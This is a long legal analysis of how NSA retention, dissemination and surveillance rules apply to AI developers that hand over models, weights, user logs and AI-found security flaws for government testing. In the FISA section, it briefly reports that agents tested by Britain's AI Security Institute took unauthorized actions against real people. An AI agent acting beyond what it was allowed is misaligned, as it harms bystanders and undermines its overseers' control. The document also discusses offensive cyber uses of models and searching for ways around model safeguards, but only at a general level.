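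When the time runs out, the NSA must delete "all USPI (including any information that may contain USPI)", meaning U.S. person information, from its "automated systems of records". The words in parentheses mean that the NSA must delete the whole of any file that nobody has evaluated. Once someone has read a file, the NSA can separate the names from the rest. The manual encourages this by requiring the agency to judge permanent retention at the most specific level practicable. In the example, the NSA could delete the names of the company and its six engineers in 2031 and keep the explanation of how the safeguards work. The deletion rule does not mention paper copies, so the manual's general provisions and the agency's records schedules govern their disposal.

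### The test for permanent retention

To keep U.S. person information permanently, the NSA must reasonably believe that this is necessary for an authorized intelligence mission or function. The information must also fit at least one of two descriptions:

- The NSA lawfully collected it, or received it from another intelligence agency or another part of defense intelligence, and it falls into one of the manual's 13 collection categories.
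- The NSA collected it incidentally, meaning without deliberately seeking it, or received it from one of those other bodies, and it is necessary to understand or assess foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

The agency may also keep information for oversight, accountability or redress, when a law or court order requires it, or when the Attorney General, the NSA's inspector general or the Pentagon's oversight official directs it to.

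One of the 13 collection categories is information about a U.S. person who has consented to its collection. A developer that agreed to hand over its file therefore met the second requirement for permanent retention by doing so. The manual does not require separate consent to permanent retention, so this may apply even if the developer thought it was lending the file for a month.

The company could argue that it consented only to a 30-day test, but the category refers to consent to "such collection", and collection is complete once the NSA has received the file. An explicit deletion date would protect the company much better than an argument about what it meant to consent to. The six engineers have a better argument, because their employer's consent is not obviously theirs. The NSA would need another ground to keep their names, though it has little reason to want them.

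The other requirement, necessity for an intelligence mission, is harder to meet, at least in principle. Under the manual, a reasonable belief must rest on facts that someone can articulate, not on hunches. A safety test of a commercial model would hardly be enough.

But an intelligence use would solve that problem. In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, the White House ordered the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing foreign AI technologies, in coordination with the intelligence agencies. An analyst studying a Chinese model might need an American developer's file to tell what the Chinese company copied. The more useful the file is for intelligence, the stronger the case for keeping it, whereas a wary developer would want a retention rule to work the opposite way.

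The manual is also oddly lenient about who may approve permanent retention. A five-year extension requires approval from the Director or a single delegate, along with written findings. Permanent retention requires a determination by the NSA, but the manual does not name an official who must make it. The agency must have documented procedures for retaining such information, and must record the reason and who approved it.

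### When the five years do not begin

No deadline applies to unintelligible information until the NSA has processed it into an intelligible form. The manual's examples are information that the agency "cannot decrypt or understand in the original format". The rule makes sense for intercepted foreign messages but has some strange results for AI companies. Code-breakers may need many years to read an intercepted message, and they cannot judge beforehand whether it mentions an American.

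Suppose a cautious developer delivers its model encrypted, to run only on protected hardware, and keeps control of the key. If the NSA still has the encrypted copy after the test and cannot decrypt it, the manual's five-year period has not begun, so the developer's own encryption has delayed the deadline. If the NSA's code-breakers first opened the file on September 1, 2040, they could keep it for evaluation until 2045.

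The manual also requires the agency, "to the extent practicable", to process unintelligible information into an intelligible form. Read literally, this would direct the NSA to break the lock on a cooperating company's locked file. It is hard to believe the drafters intended that, and the NSA's lawyers would have good reason not to read it that way. A developer could still ask for a term that forbids it.

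Unencrypted weights raise a different problem. The NSA can run them on the first day but cannot read any personal details directly from them. If the weights are "information that may contain" U.S. person information, the rules on evaluation and deletion apply to them, but when do the five years start?

The developer would argue that running the model makes the weights intelligible, so the retention period begins with the first answer. The NSA could argue that only the answer is intelligible. An answer that contains an American's name would then have its own deadline, while the weights would have none until researchers learn to extract the rest of the information in them. The developer's reading seems better, because it would be odd to call a file unintelligible when the agency uses it every day. But the question matters only if the weights count as possible U.S. person information, which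 is doubtful.

### Sharing outside the NSA

Procedure 4 governs dissemination, which means passing information outside the agency by any means, including word of mouth or giving an outsider access to it. The NSA may disseminate U.S. person information only if it collected or kept that information properly, and only through employees trained in the procedure. The recipient and the reason must also fit one of nine grounds, several of which could apply to a developer's file.

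The NSA may send the file to another intelligence agency, such as the CIA, so that the recipient can decide whether the file is relevant to its work and whether its own rules let it keep the file. The NSA may share the information with other parts of the Defense Department, including its contractors, and with the rest of the federal government only if it reasonably believes that the recipient needs the information for a lawful mission or function. This second rule would cover the civilian testers at CAISI, as well as Cyber Command, which is a separate body although the NSA Director commands it.

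A foreign government must have a similar need. Before the NSA could give the file to GCHQ, the Director or a delegate would also have to determine that sharing it was consistent with international agreements and the policy on disclosure to foreigners. The determination must cover protection against misuse and the potential harm to "any individual". The manual does not mention harm to a company's business.

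Consent also allows the NSA to disseminate information to anyone. The agency may also disseminate information when a statute, an executive order, a presidential directive or guidance from the National Security Council requires it, so a president who wanted several agencies to see what developers had submitted could order the NSA to share it.

The manual usually requires the NSA's Director or a single delegate to approve sending a large amount of unevaluated U.S. person information to anyone outside the Intelligence Community, and to find that a smaller amount would not be enough. The Director or a delegate must also approve sharing with civilian agencies or foreign governments for unusual purposes. Cybersecurity is listed as a usual purpose, so sharing the results of a hacking test would not need that approval.

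The most interesting ground covers outsiders who help the NSA with its work, such as a private laboratory that analyzes part of a model. Except in exceptional circumstances, the NSA must inform them that they should:

- use the information only for that limited purpose
- safeguard it properly
- return or destroy it when they have finished
- not pass it on without the NSA's approval.

A developer would want almost exactly these terms from the NSA. The agency applies a purpose limitation to its helpers, meaning that they may not use information obtained for one purpose for another. But the manual does not impose the same terms on the NSA when a company lends it material.

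### From the defenders to the spies

Procedure 4 governs dissemination, which the manual defines as sharing outside a "Defense Intelligence Component". The whole of the NSA is one component, so the procedure does not cover sharing within it. If an employee who tests models for defensive purposes gives the developer's file to a colleague who breaks into foreign networks, that is not dissemination. It is not collection either, because the NSA already collected the file on September 1. The manual therefore requires no new approval, finding or notice to the company. Procedure 4 would apply if the employee gave the file to Cyber Command's hackers.

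If the NSA received the file as National Manager, the transfer brings it under the manual, but it is unclear when the five years start. The developer could argue that the five years started on September 1, 2026, because information is collected on receipt. The NSA could reply that the manual did not apply until the day of the transfer.

Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) describes the agency's Cybersecurity Directorate, under David Imbordino, as working on both intelligence collection and cyberdefense. If that directorate tests the models, the people who receive a developer's file may already do both jobs, so the file may be available for intelligence work without being transferred.

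What remains are the manual's general protections for U.S. person information, which apply to everyone in the agency:

- **Mission need.** Only employees with the right clearance, the right access permissions and a "mission requirement" may see or use the information.
- **Searches.** Electronic searches must be relevant to the intelligence mission or another authorized purpose, and employees must tailor them to return as little irrelevant information about Americans as practicable. The agency needs written procedures for documenting why someone searched unevaluated material in order to find an American.
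- **Marking.** The NSA must take reasonable measures to tag files that contain U.S. person information. Where it cannot tag each file in a database, a warning banner may be enough.
- **Audit.** The agency must take reasonable steps to audit who opens its systems, and must periodically audit searches. Oversight officials also review how well the protections work.

These restrictions can stop an employee from looking up an acquaintance or browsing a developer's file out of curiosity, and an audit may catch someone who does, but none of them is a purpose limitation. The manual requires a link to some authorized purpose, which need not be the one for which the company provided the file. An employee planning an operation against a foreign network has a mission requirement, and a search for a way around a model's safeguards is relevant to the intelligence mission if a foreign government uses that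 model.

The manual bans the NSA outright from collecting information solely to monitor people's exercise of their constitutional rights, and from engaging in intelligence activities to affect the political process in the United States. These bans protect citizens but do not help a company that wants its trade secrets used only for testing.

Enhanced safeguards come closest to a barrier between the NSA's evaluation and intelligence sides. When a collection raises special circumstances, the Director or a delegate must consider how the agency will use the information, and may order separate storage or require higher-level approval for access. These measures would suit evaluation material well, but they are discretionary. The trigger is also a large or sensitive body of information about Americans, so a short document that contains a developer's most valuable secret but names only a few Americans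 would probably not qualify.

The manual allows the NSA Director to issue implementing instructions, which could impose a stricter rule. The White House order left the requirements on use to the unpublished framework, so any real purpose limitation is probably there or in an agreement with a developer.

### Earlier evaluations of private technology

Some of the distrust comes from the NSA's history of evaluating other people's technology. In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, adopted a cipher from IBM as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and other businesses used for decades. The NSA assessed the design. In a summary of its inquiry into the agency's role, published in 1978, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped with the cipher's substitution tables, but had not tampered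 with the design.

A short key makes a cipher easier to break by trying every possibility, and few organizations were better equipped to do that than the NSA. The NSA wanted a 48-bit key and settled for 56 bits, according to Thomas Johnson's declassified internal history of the agency. The tables turned out to be good. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in the company's research journal in 1994 that they resisted differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that academic researchers published only around 1990. IBM had known about the attack in the 1970s but kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publishing the design principles would have revealed it. The NSA did not sabotage DES, but its interests as a code-breaker affected both the cipher and what IBM could publish about it.

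The program that most resembles today's began after the Defense Department set up a computer security center at the NSA in 1981. In 1983 the center published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for grading the security of commercial computer systems. Manufacturers volunteered their products for evaluation and gave the center internal design documents under agreements that protected proprietary information. A good grade helped them sell to the government, so they had a strong commercial reason to cooperate. AI developers have a similar reason, but model weights, unlike design documents, are a complete working product that the NSA's intelligence branch could use itself.

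In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA's surveillance, President Obama appointed a group of outside experts to review it. Their report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, recommended making the NSA's defensive arm, then called the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency within the Defense Department. The group was concerned about the conflict of interest in having one agency both repair flaws and exploit them. It also expected companies and academics to work more readily with defenders who did not belong to a spy agency.

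The NSA did the reverse in 2016, when its director, Michael Rogers, merged the Information Assurance Directorate with the Signals Intelligence Directorate to form a single Directorate of Operations. In 2019 the agency created the present Cybersecurity Directorate, which it announced would unify its foreign-intelligence and cyberdefense missions, so the change was not a return to the old division.

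### The case for one agency

Rogers argued that the separation between the two directorates no longer suited the work. Governments, companies and foreign militaries now use much the same equipment and software, so people who know how to break into a network also know how to defend one. Intelligence officers learn which tools foreign hackers are building, and defenders need to know this quickly. Few people have these skills, and two agencies would have to compete for them.

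The argument is a good one for AI, because someone testing whether a model is dangerously good at hacking should know what it takes to hack a well-defended network. The NSA's offensive staff know this better than almost anyone in government. Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, made a related argument, saying it would be "insane" not to give the NSA "the most capable hacking tools", according to Defense One (2026).

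But most of these benefits come from spies sharing what they know with defenders. A developer worries that its file will go from the defenders to the spies, and the case for a combined agency does not require that. An offensive specialist could join a test, give an opinion and leave the file behind. The NSA might answer that people cannot forget what they have read. That is true, but it is a better reason to restrict who joins the test than to let the intelligence side keep copies.

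### The same model in both jobs

The NSA was using an AI model for its own work before the testing program existed. In late April, five weeks before the executive order, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and CAISI had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview but CISA did not.

Some of the early work was defensive. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who said that Anthropic and U.S. intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems. The tests were part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing critical software. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Warner made a stronger claim, that the model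 "broke into" almost all classified systems.

The evidence of offensive use comes from anonymous sources. In its June report on the Anthropic engineers at the NSA, the Financial Times wrote that the agency was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the agency could use the model to break into networks in China or Iran, but it was unclear whether the engineers took part in active operations. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead described the same arrangement as support for "evaluation and hardening" of commercial models. Both accounts may be right, since engineers who adapt a model for one of these jobs also learn how it performs in the other.

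The New York Times's August report on the NSA's experiments with Mythos was more cautious about how far the offensive work had gone. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), the version published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes tests of the model's potential against foreign networks, not operations. The NSA kept using Mythos although the Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products. NSA officials defended this by arguing that finding and repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without the model. A former senior official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament", which sounds more like an argument about offense than defense.

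No public evidence shows that the NSA has used material from a pre-release test in an intelligence operation. But the NSA may find it hard to keep testing and operations separate, because its staff could learn during a test how to use a model most effectively and apply that knowledge to the version they later use in operations.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, has said that people will always check the agency's use of AI for "complete compliance with the law", Defense One reported. That check might not stop an analyst from using a developer's description of its safeguards to plan an operation against a foreign user of the model, because the manual would allow this if the operation was itself lawful and the analyst needed the description for it.

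## Do FISA and its minimization procedures apply to a voluntary handover?

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) and its minimization procedures mostly do not apply to a voluntary handover. FISA regulates how the government gets information from people who have not agreed to provide it, and a developer that submits its model for testing has agreed. FISA gives more protection to a company that refuses, because the NSA cannot simply tap an American developer's email to get what it declined to share. The Act also matters when a company's secrets or its users' conversations reach the NSA through surveillance. If the company passes on those conversations itself, other federal laws matter more.

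### What counts as electronic surveillance

FISA created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), to get an order the government must usually show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and is using, or about to use, the account or place the government wants to watch.

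The government generally needs such an order for "electronic surveillance", which 50 U.S.C. 1801(f) defines as any of four activities:

- acquiring the contents of wire or radio communications by intentionally targeting a particular, known U.S. person in the United States
- acquiring, inside the United States, the contents of a wire communication to or from someone in the country, without the consent of any party to it
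- intentionally acquiring the contents of a radio communication when the sender and all intended recipients are in the United States
- installing or using a device in the United States to monitor for information that does not come from a wire or radio communication.

All four of FISA's definitions of electronic surveillance involve an "electronic, mechanical, or other surveillance device". A voluntary handover falls outside all four because of consent. The definition covering wire communications does not apply if any party to the communication consents. The other three apply only where someone has a reasonable expectation of privacy and the police would need a warrant, and the police do not need a warrant to examine something the owner freely shows them.

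The NSA is not conducting surveillance when a developer emails it a technical file, because the sender has consented and the NSA is the recipient. The same is true if the developer delivers the file on a hard drive, because no surveillance device is involved. An NSA employee who questions a model is a party to the conversation, so recording the answers is not surveillance either.

FISA's rules on physical searches also depend on whether the police would need a warrant. FISA's business-records provision covers only compelled disclosure. Congress let the broad version lapse in March 2020, and the older version that remains applies only to common carriers, lodging businesses, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies.

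Suppose instead that a developer declines the 30 days of early access and the NSA still wants to know its training method. Reading the engineers' email would be electronic surveillance of known U.S. persons. The NSA would have to persuade the court that the engineers or the company were probably agents of a foreign power, and it could not do that for an ordinary American developer.

A company that cooperates keeps some of this protection, because consent has limits. In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the scope of a person's consent to a search is what a reasonable observer would have understood it to be. A developer that gives NSA testers an account on its servers has not agreed to let them read the staff's internal messages on the same network. If the testers read those messages anyway, FISA could apply. But this argument works only against a new acquisition. FISA's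 definition of surveillance does not cover testers who take a file they already have and use it for a second purpose.

FISA could also apply if a test went wrong. In July, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing took unauthorized actions against real people. If an agent under the NSA's control broke into an American's mailbox and copied the messages, the owner would not have consented. FISA's criminal penalties cover only intentional surveillance, so an accident would probably not be a crime. But when the sender and all the recipients are in the United States, the Act requires the agency to destroy unintentionally acquired messages as soon as it recognizes them, unless the Attorney General finds that they indicate a threat of death or serious injury.

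### Minimization and the word "unconsenting"

FISA also requires minimization procedures, which limit what an agency may do with information about Americans that its surveillance picks up. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) quotes the main parts of the definition in 50 U.S.C. 1801(h). As far as the country's need for foreign intelligence allows, the procedures must limit how much private information "concerning unconsenting United States persons" an agency acquires and keeps, and must bar the agency from sharing it. They must also bar the agency from sharing other private information in a form that identifies an American without that person's consent, unless the identity is necessary to understand foreign intelligence. They must allow the agency to keep and share evidence of a crime for law enforcement.

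The Defense Department's manual mainly protects information that identifies a U.S. person, which probably leaves out a training method with the names removed. An AI company's lawyer would have a better argument under FISA's word "concerning", because an unpublished training method still concerns the company that invented it, even without the names.

FISA's minimization procedures do not apply to a voluntary handover, because they govern surveillance and a handover involves none. The NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) define "acquisition" as collecting, by electronic means, a non-public communication to which the government "is not an intended party". The NSA is an intended party to everything a developer sends it, so a handover falls outside that definition.

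Even without that obstacle, the company would have to show that it was "unconsenting", at least for uses beyond the test it agreed to. The same procedures define consent much as the manual does, but add that the person must know enough to understand what the NSA may do. For a company that hands over its files, this definition only helps interpret "consent" in the manual.

### The five-year limit in 50 U.S.C. 1813

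Section 309 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2015, now 50 U.S.C. 1813, also sets a limit for communications that intelligence agencies collect without a court order, subpoena or similar process. The limit covers nonpublic telephone and electronic communications, including stored ones, that an agency acquires "without the consent of a person who is a party". It applies if the agency can reasonably expect its intelligence collection activity to pick up communications to or from a U.S. person.

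An agency may keep such communications for no more than five years, unless:

- it has determined that they are foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or necessary to understand it
- they are reasonably believed to be evidence of a crime and a law enforcement agency holds them
- they are enciphered or seem to have a secret meaning
- everyone party to them is reasonably believed to be a non-U.S. person
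- keeping them is necessary to protect against an imminent threat to human life
- the agency needs them for technical assurance or legal compliance, such as a court's order to preserve evidence
- the head of the agency decides that national security requires keeping them longer, and explains this in writing to the congressional intelligence committees.

The statute's limit does not cover what a developer hands over about itself. The developer is a party to its own emails and consents to the NSA having them, and a file of model weights is hardly a communication. A separate five-year deadline, from the manual's rules on volunteered information, may still apply to names in the documents. The statute's limit may cover customers' conversations, since the customers may not have consented.

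### The signals-intelligence annex

The NSA intercepts many communications outside FISA, mostly abroad, under Executive Order 12333. The manual's annex for this work, DoD Manual S-5240.01-A, took effect in January 2021. It adds rules for collecting, processing, searching, keeping and sharing signals intelligence to the manual's general rules. The annex covers all communications intelligence that the NSA and the military's code-breakers produce under the NSA Director's signals-intelligence authority. It covers radar emissions, telemetry and similar signals only where collecting them raises a Fourth Amendment question. It does not govern surveillance under FISA, except in an appendix about American targets abroad.

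A developer's file does not become signals intelligence just because a signals-intelligence agency receives it. The U.S. government has long defined communications intelligence as information derived from foreign communications by someone other than the intended recipient. A file that an American company sends to the NSA does not meet this definition, because the communication is not foreign and the NSA is its intended recipient.

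The NSA could also intercept the same file, for example if Chinese hackers stole it from the developer and sent it to Beijing. The intercepted copy would be signals intelligence and the annex would apply to it, whereas the copy the developer provided comes only under the general manual, if the manual applies at all. An analyst who wanted to read the contents could then choose the copy with the less restrictive rules.

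Under the annex, if the NSA gives a foreign partner equipment, money or other help to collect signals intelligence on a particular U.S. person, the NSA must treat the operation as its own. So it could not avoid the rules by helping GCHQ spy on an American developer that refused to cooperate. But the annex gives the developer no enforceable rights, even if the NSA breaks this rule.

### What happened to Section 702

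Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certified what kinds of foreign intelligence they wanted and which procedures the agencies would follow. If the surveillance court approved, the two officials could direct American communications companies to help for up to a year. The NSA chose the individual targets, and it could not target Americans or anyone inside the United States.

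Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. According to The Washington Times (2026), Congress extended it by ten days and then, on April 30, agreed to a second short extension after the Senate declined to take up a three-year renewal that the House had passed. The second extension ran until June 12. By then, CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported, Democrats were opposing any extension because President Trump had picked Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. Section 702 lapsed on the night of June 12, along with the rest of FISA's Title VII. In mid-July the Senate held a hearing on another nominee, Jay Clayton, which was supposed to revive a bipartisan renewal. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found little urgency in Congress.

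The surveillance continued after June, though, because the law's transition rules keep existing orders, authorizations and directives in effect until they expire. The court interpreted similar rules this way in 2008, after Yahoo refused to follow a directive issued under a law that had since expired. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the court approved a year of surveillance in March 2026, so it can continue under the court's supervision until March 2027. Companies that comply with existing directives keep their protection from lawsuits, and the court can hold a company in contempt for ignoring an order to comply.

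Without a renewal, the government will generally need an individual order for each target after March 2027. In early June the chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to identify other ways to collect the same intelligence and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

### When a foreign target writes to an engineer

Section 702's minimization procedures can apply to a developer's secrets even when the developer has no part in the surveillance. For example, the NSA might be lawfully monitoring the email account of a researcher at a Chinese government laboratory when an engineer at an American developer replies to one of his emails with unpublished notes on a training method.

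The NSA may not target the engineer or her employer. It also may not target the researcher in order to target her, which is called reverse targeting. But if he is a genuine target, the NSA acquires both sides of the exchange.

In September 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released that year's version of the NSA's procedures, the latest made public (ODNI, 2025). According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, it is very similar to the 2024 version, and the changes for the NSA concern lawyers' communications with clients and the vetting of travelers. The procedures that the court reportedly approved in March 2026 were still secret in late June.

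An analyst who opens the exchange first determines whether it is foreign or domestic. It is foreign because one of the two people is outside the United States. If the researcher turns out to have been in California that week, the NSA must treat the message as domestic and destroy it promptly, unless the Director decides in writing that one of a few exceptions applies.

The analyst then considers whether the exchange contains foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. To count as foreign intelligence under FISA, information about a foreigner need only "relate to" national defense, security or another listed subject, but information concerning a U.S. person must be "necessary to" it. The engineer's notes must meet the higher standard because they describe an American company's work. A developer's best ideas are the most likely to meet it, since a Chinese government laboratory now has the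 notes and an analyst could reasonably conclude that reading them is necessary to judge what the laboratory will build next.

How long the NSA may keep the exchange depends on what is in it:

| Material in the exchange | How long the NSA may keep it |
|---|---|
| Information about the company that is clearly irrelevant to the purpose of the surveillance and not evidence of a crime | Until the NSA recognizes it as such |
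| A foreign message that the NSA has not yet found to meet another test for keeping it | Five years after the court-approved certification expires, unless the head of the NSA's Operations Directorate approves longer for that category of messages |
| Information that the rules would allow the NSA to share under the company's name | No fixed limit |
| Encrypted text | As long as it is of use in code-breaking, then five years from the date the NSA decrypts it |
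| Technical information such as encryption algorithms, keys and login credentials | As long as the NSA uses it for code-breaking or to make other information readable |

The five years start when the certification expires, not when the NSA gets the message. If the certification behind this exchange runs to March 2027, the ordinary deadline is March 2032. That is about six months later than the manual's deadline for a file that the same company volunteered on September 1, 2026.

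The exception for technical information exists because code-breakers reuse what they learn. For example, a password found in one message may unlock many others. For most developers, the exception would cover only incidental details, such as an access key that the engineer pasted into her reply. But some AI companies now do research on the mathematics behind encryption. If the engineer's notes had described a new way to break a cipher, the NSA could have kept the method for as long as its code-breakers were using it, even though the method belonged to an American company.

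There are also exceptions for security flaws. The NSA may keep a message that turns out to be domestic if the sender or recipient was a proper target and the message is necessary to understand a communications-security vulnerability in a government or national security system. It may keep the message for as long as it helps to identify the flaw or defend against it. A separate provision lets the NSA use intercepted material to check whether its own systems have been compromised, and keep it for a year solely for that purpose. These exceptions are for defense and give the NSA no general permission to collect flaws for later attacks, although it might have a foreign intelligence reason to keep the same message.

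If an analyst later searches the unprocessed material for the developer's name, the search must generally be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, and the NSA must keep a record of the search term.

When sharing what it learned, the NSA would normally replace the developer's name with a phrase like "a U.S. company". As under the manual, this hides the source of the training method but not the method. The NSA may include the name if the recipient needs it for official duties and one of ten grounds applies. Several grounds fit an AI developer well, including that a foreign power may be targeting the company for intelligence purposes and that the name is necessary to understand a network vulnerability. The CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center can receive the messages in raw form if they have identified the target to the NSA, but they must follow their own court-approved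 procedures.

The NSA may also give raw messages to a foreign government, such as Britain's, for help with translation or technical analysis. The foreign agency may use information about a person only to provide that help. The manual sets a similar limit for the NSA's other outside helpers.

### Can the government demand foreign users' conversations?

An AI company's foreign customers include people the NSA would like to watch. A military engineer in Iran, for example, may tell a chatbot more about his problems than he tells his colleagues. Section 702 would have been an obvious way to get his conversations if the AI company was an "electronic communication service provider". No public evidence shows that an AI company has received a Section 702 directive, but these directives are secret.

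Before 2024 the definition covered telephone companies, services that let users send or receive electronic communications, public computer storage and processing services, and other communication services with access to people's messages. A chatbot does not fit the category of messaging services perfectly. In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001) a federal court in California held that Amazon did not provide an electronic communication service merely because customers could send it messages. A chatbot company could argue that it, too, is only one party to an exchange. But the government would have a good case even under the older wording, because the company also processes and stores data for the public, and ChatGPT has had group chats between users since late 2025.

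The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 made the government's case for treating an AI developer as an "electronic communication service provider" much stronger. It expanded the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store electronic communications. Congress excluded hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but not AI companies. The change followed rulings in 2022 and 2023 that a particular company, reportedly a data center operator, did not qualify. The Justice Department promised senators that it would use the new category only for the type of provider in that case. A later administration could drop that promise, and a developer with its own data centers might be covered even if the promise is kept.

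After the June repeal, an AI company that received its first directive in September could argue that the government no longer had the power to issue it, because the transition rules preserve directives that already existed. The government would answer that the authorization of March 2026 also remains in effect, and that directing companies to help is part of carrying it out. A bill before Congress, S. 3893, would narrow the definition of a provider, and H.R. 8035 would renew Section 702 as it was.

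Even a valid directive would not let the NSA ask for the developer's weights or technical documents, because a directive covers only the communications of foreign targets and the developer cannot be a target. The NSA would get the Iranian engineer's questions and the model's answers, and the court-approved procedures would apply to anything in them about Americans.

### User logs in a test

A company could also provide customers' conversations without a directive, most likely because it suspected some customers of copying its model. FISA does not clearly regulate this. Its definition of a wire communication covers messages only while they travel over a carrier's lines, so it does not cover logs stored on a company's disks. Copying logs that the company chose to provide is also hard to describe as using a device to monitor somebody.

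The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects the customers better. It forbids public communication and computing services from voluntarily disclosing the contents of users' messages, or giving the government records about users, unless an exception applies. Customers can sue a company that violates the Act. In *Suzlon v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court in California held that the Act protects foreigners as well as Americans.

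One exception allows disclosure necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. A developer could invoke it for the accounts of a competitor that was copying its model. Another covers emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Neither applies when a developer adds a sample of ordinary conversations to its test documents because the NSA would find them interesting.

A harder question is whether the AI company is itself a party to its users' conversations. The user writes to a model, the company runs the model, and nobody else is there. The answer changes several rules at once. If the company is a party:

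- it may be able to consent to disclosure as the "intended recipient" under the Stored Communications Act
- the government can argue that this consent also takes the logs outside the five-year limit in 50 U.S.C. 1813
- any conversation with a foreign user is a communication "of" a U.S. person under the Section 702 procedures, because an American company is at one end of it.

So this reading would help the NSA when a company volunteers its logs, but the agency would have to apply the rules on Americans to every chat it obtained by directive. On the other reading, the company merely carries and stores the conversations and cannot consent for its users, so their messages keep more protection in a voluntary handover. This seems closer to what users expect, since people who ask a chatbot about an illness do not think they are writing to OpenAI's staff.

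The 2024 definition expanded who must obey a Section 702 directive, but not which companies the Stored Communications Act covers. If a court held that a chatbot was neither a communication service nor a computing service under that Act, federal law would have done little to stop its developer from volunteering users' conversations to the NSA, even though the developer could still have been subject to directives because of its data centers.

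When a company voluntarily gives the NSA a log, the surveillance court has no role in how the agency handles it. The manual's rules apply if the NSA received the log as an intelligence agency, and the five-year statutory limit applies if the collection was an intelligence activity and the users did not consent. The government therefore has a reason to prefer voluntary handovers, particularly once the last Section 702 directives expire.

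### The rule on foreign trade secrets

American intelligence law has a rule about trade secrets, but it protects foreign companies. In January 2014, after the Snowden leaks, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28). It allowed agencies to collect foreign private commercial information and trade secrets through signals intelligence only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies, not to give American companies a commercial advantage. The United States had long accused China of stealing secrets for Chinese companies, and the directive let it say that its own agencies did not do the same.

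President Biden repeated the rule in Executive Order 14086 in October 2022 and revoked most of PPD-28 the same day, including its version of the rule. The NSA's *Collection, Processing, Querying, Retention, and Dissemination of Signals Intelligence Information and Data* (2023) put the order into effect within the agency. The order still appears to be in force. President Trump left it in place through 2025, and the agreement that lets American companies bring Europeans' personal data to the United States depends on it, so revoking it would hurt many of the companies he wants to help.

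The rule does not protect Anthropic or OpenAI when they submit a model, because their secrets are American and a voluntary handover is not signals intelligence. The rule also bars collection for only one purpose, so even if it covered American companies, it would not prevent the NSA from using a developer's training method in its own operations.

A French developer such as Mistral is better off in one respect, since the NSA may not intercept its secrets to help OpenAI compete with it. But the exception for national security is wide, and in June the White House told the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting foreign AI technologies. The NSA could take Mistral's training method to find out whether it posed a threat. The rule limits the purpose of collection, so it might not stop the NSA from later describing the method to an American developer whose models it was helping to protect.

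## May the agencies keep and exploit the security flaws a model reveals?

The NSA and GCHQ may keep and exploit these flaws under policies that the two governments wrote for themselves. Both agencies presume that they should tell a product's maker about a flaw, but either can keep one that is valuable enough for intelligence. No statute in either country requires them to disclose it. An agency still needs legal authority for any operation that exploits a flaw, such as hacking a foreign ministry, but that authority does not depend on how the agency learned of the flaw.

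Unlike a training method or a set of weights, a security flaw usually matters most to people who have no part in the test. When a model finds a flaw in an email program, the program's maker and users are at risk, and neither has an agreement with the NSA. The AI developer may have no claim to the finding, since it did not write the program and a government tester prompted the model.

Models now find security flaws in large numbers. In April 2026 alone, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished, Anthropic's Mythos found 90 "critical" bugs and 141 "important" ones in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. Microsoft was using the model to repair its own products. An NSA tester who used Mythos to examine SharePoint might have found some of the same bugs, and would have had reasons both to report them to Microsoft and to keep them secret.

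Weaknesses in ciphers are rarer than software flaws and more useful to a code-breaking agency. They are also harder to repair, because no single company can patch the underlying mathematics.

### How the American process works

The U.S. government decides what to do with security flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" are the competing interests of different agencies). The process dates from 2010, but the White House first published its charter on November 15, 2017. As The Washington Times (2017) reported, the government had recently lost control of classified hacking tools, which others then used in large attacks.

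The charter sets out these steps:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw decides whether it is "newly discovered" and "not publicly known". If so, the agency describes the flaw to the secretariat as soon as practicable and recommends either disclosing or restricting it.
2. The secretariat, which is the NSA, notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If any of them objects, they have seven business days to look for a consensus.
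4. If they find none, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which also tries to reach a consensus and otherwise votes on a preliminary decision.
5. An agency that has an interest in the flaw and disagrees with the vote may appeal to the National Security Council's committees, whose disputes can go as high as the president.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw tells the vendor, within seven business days when possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

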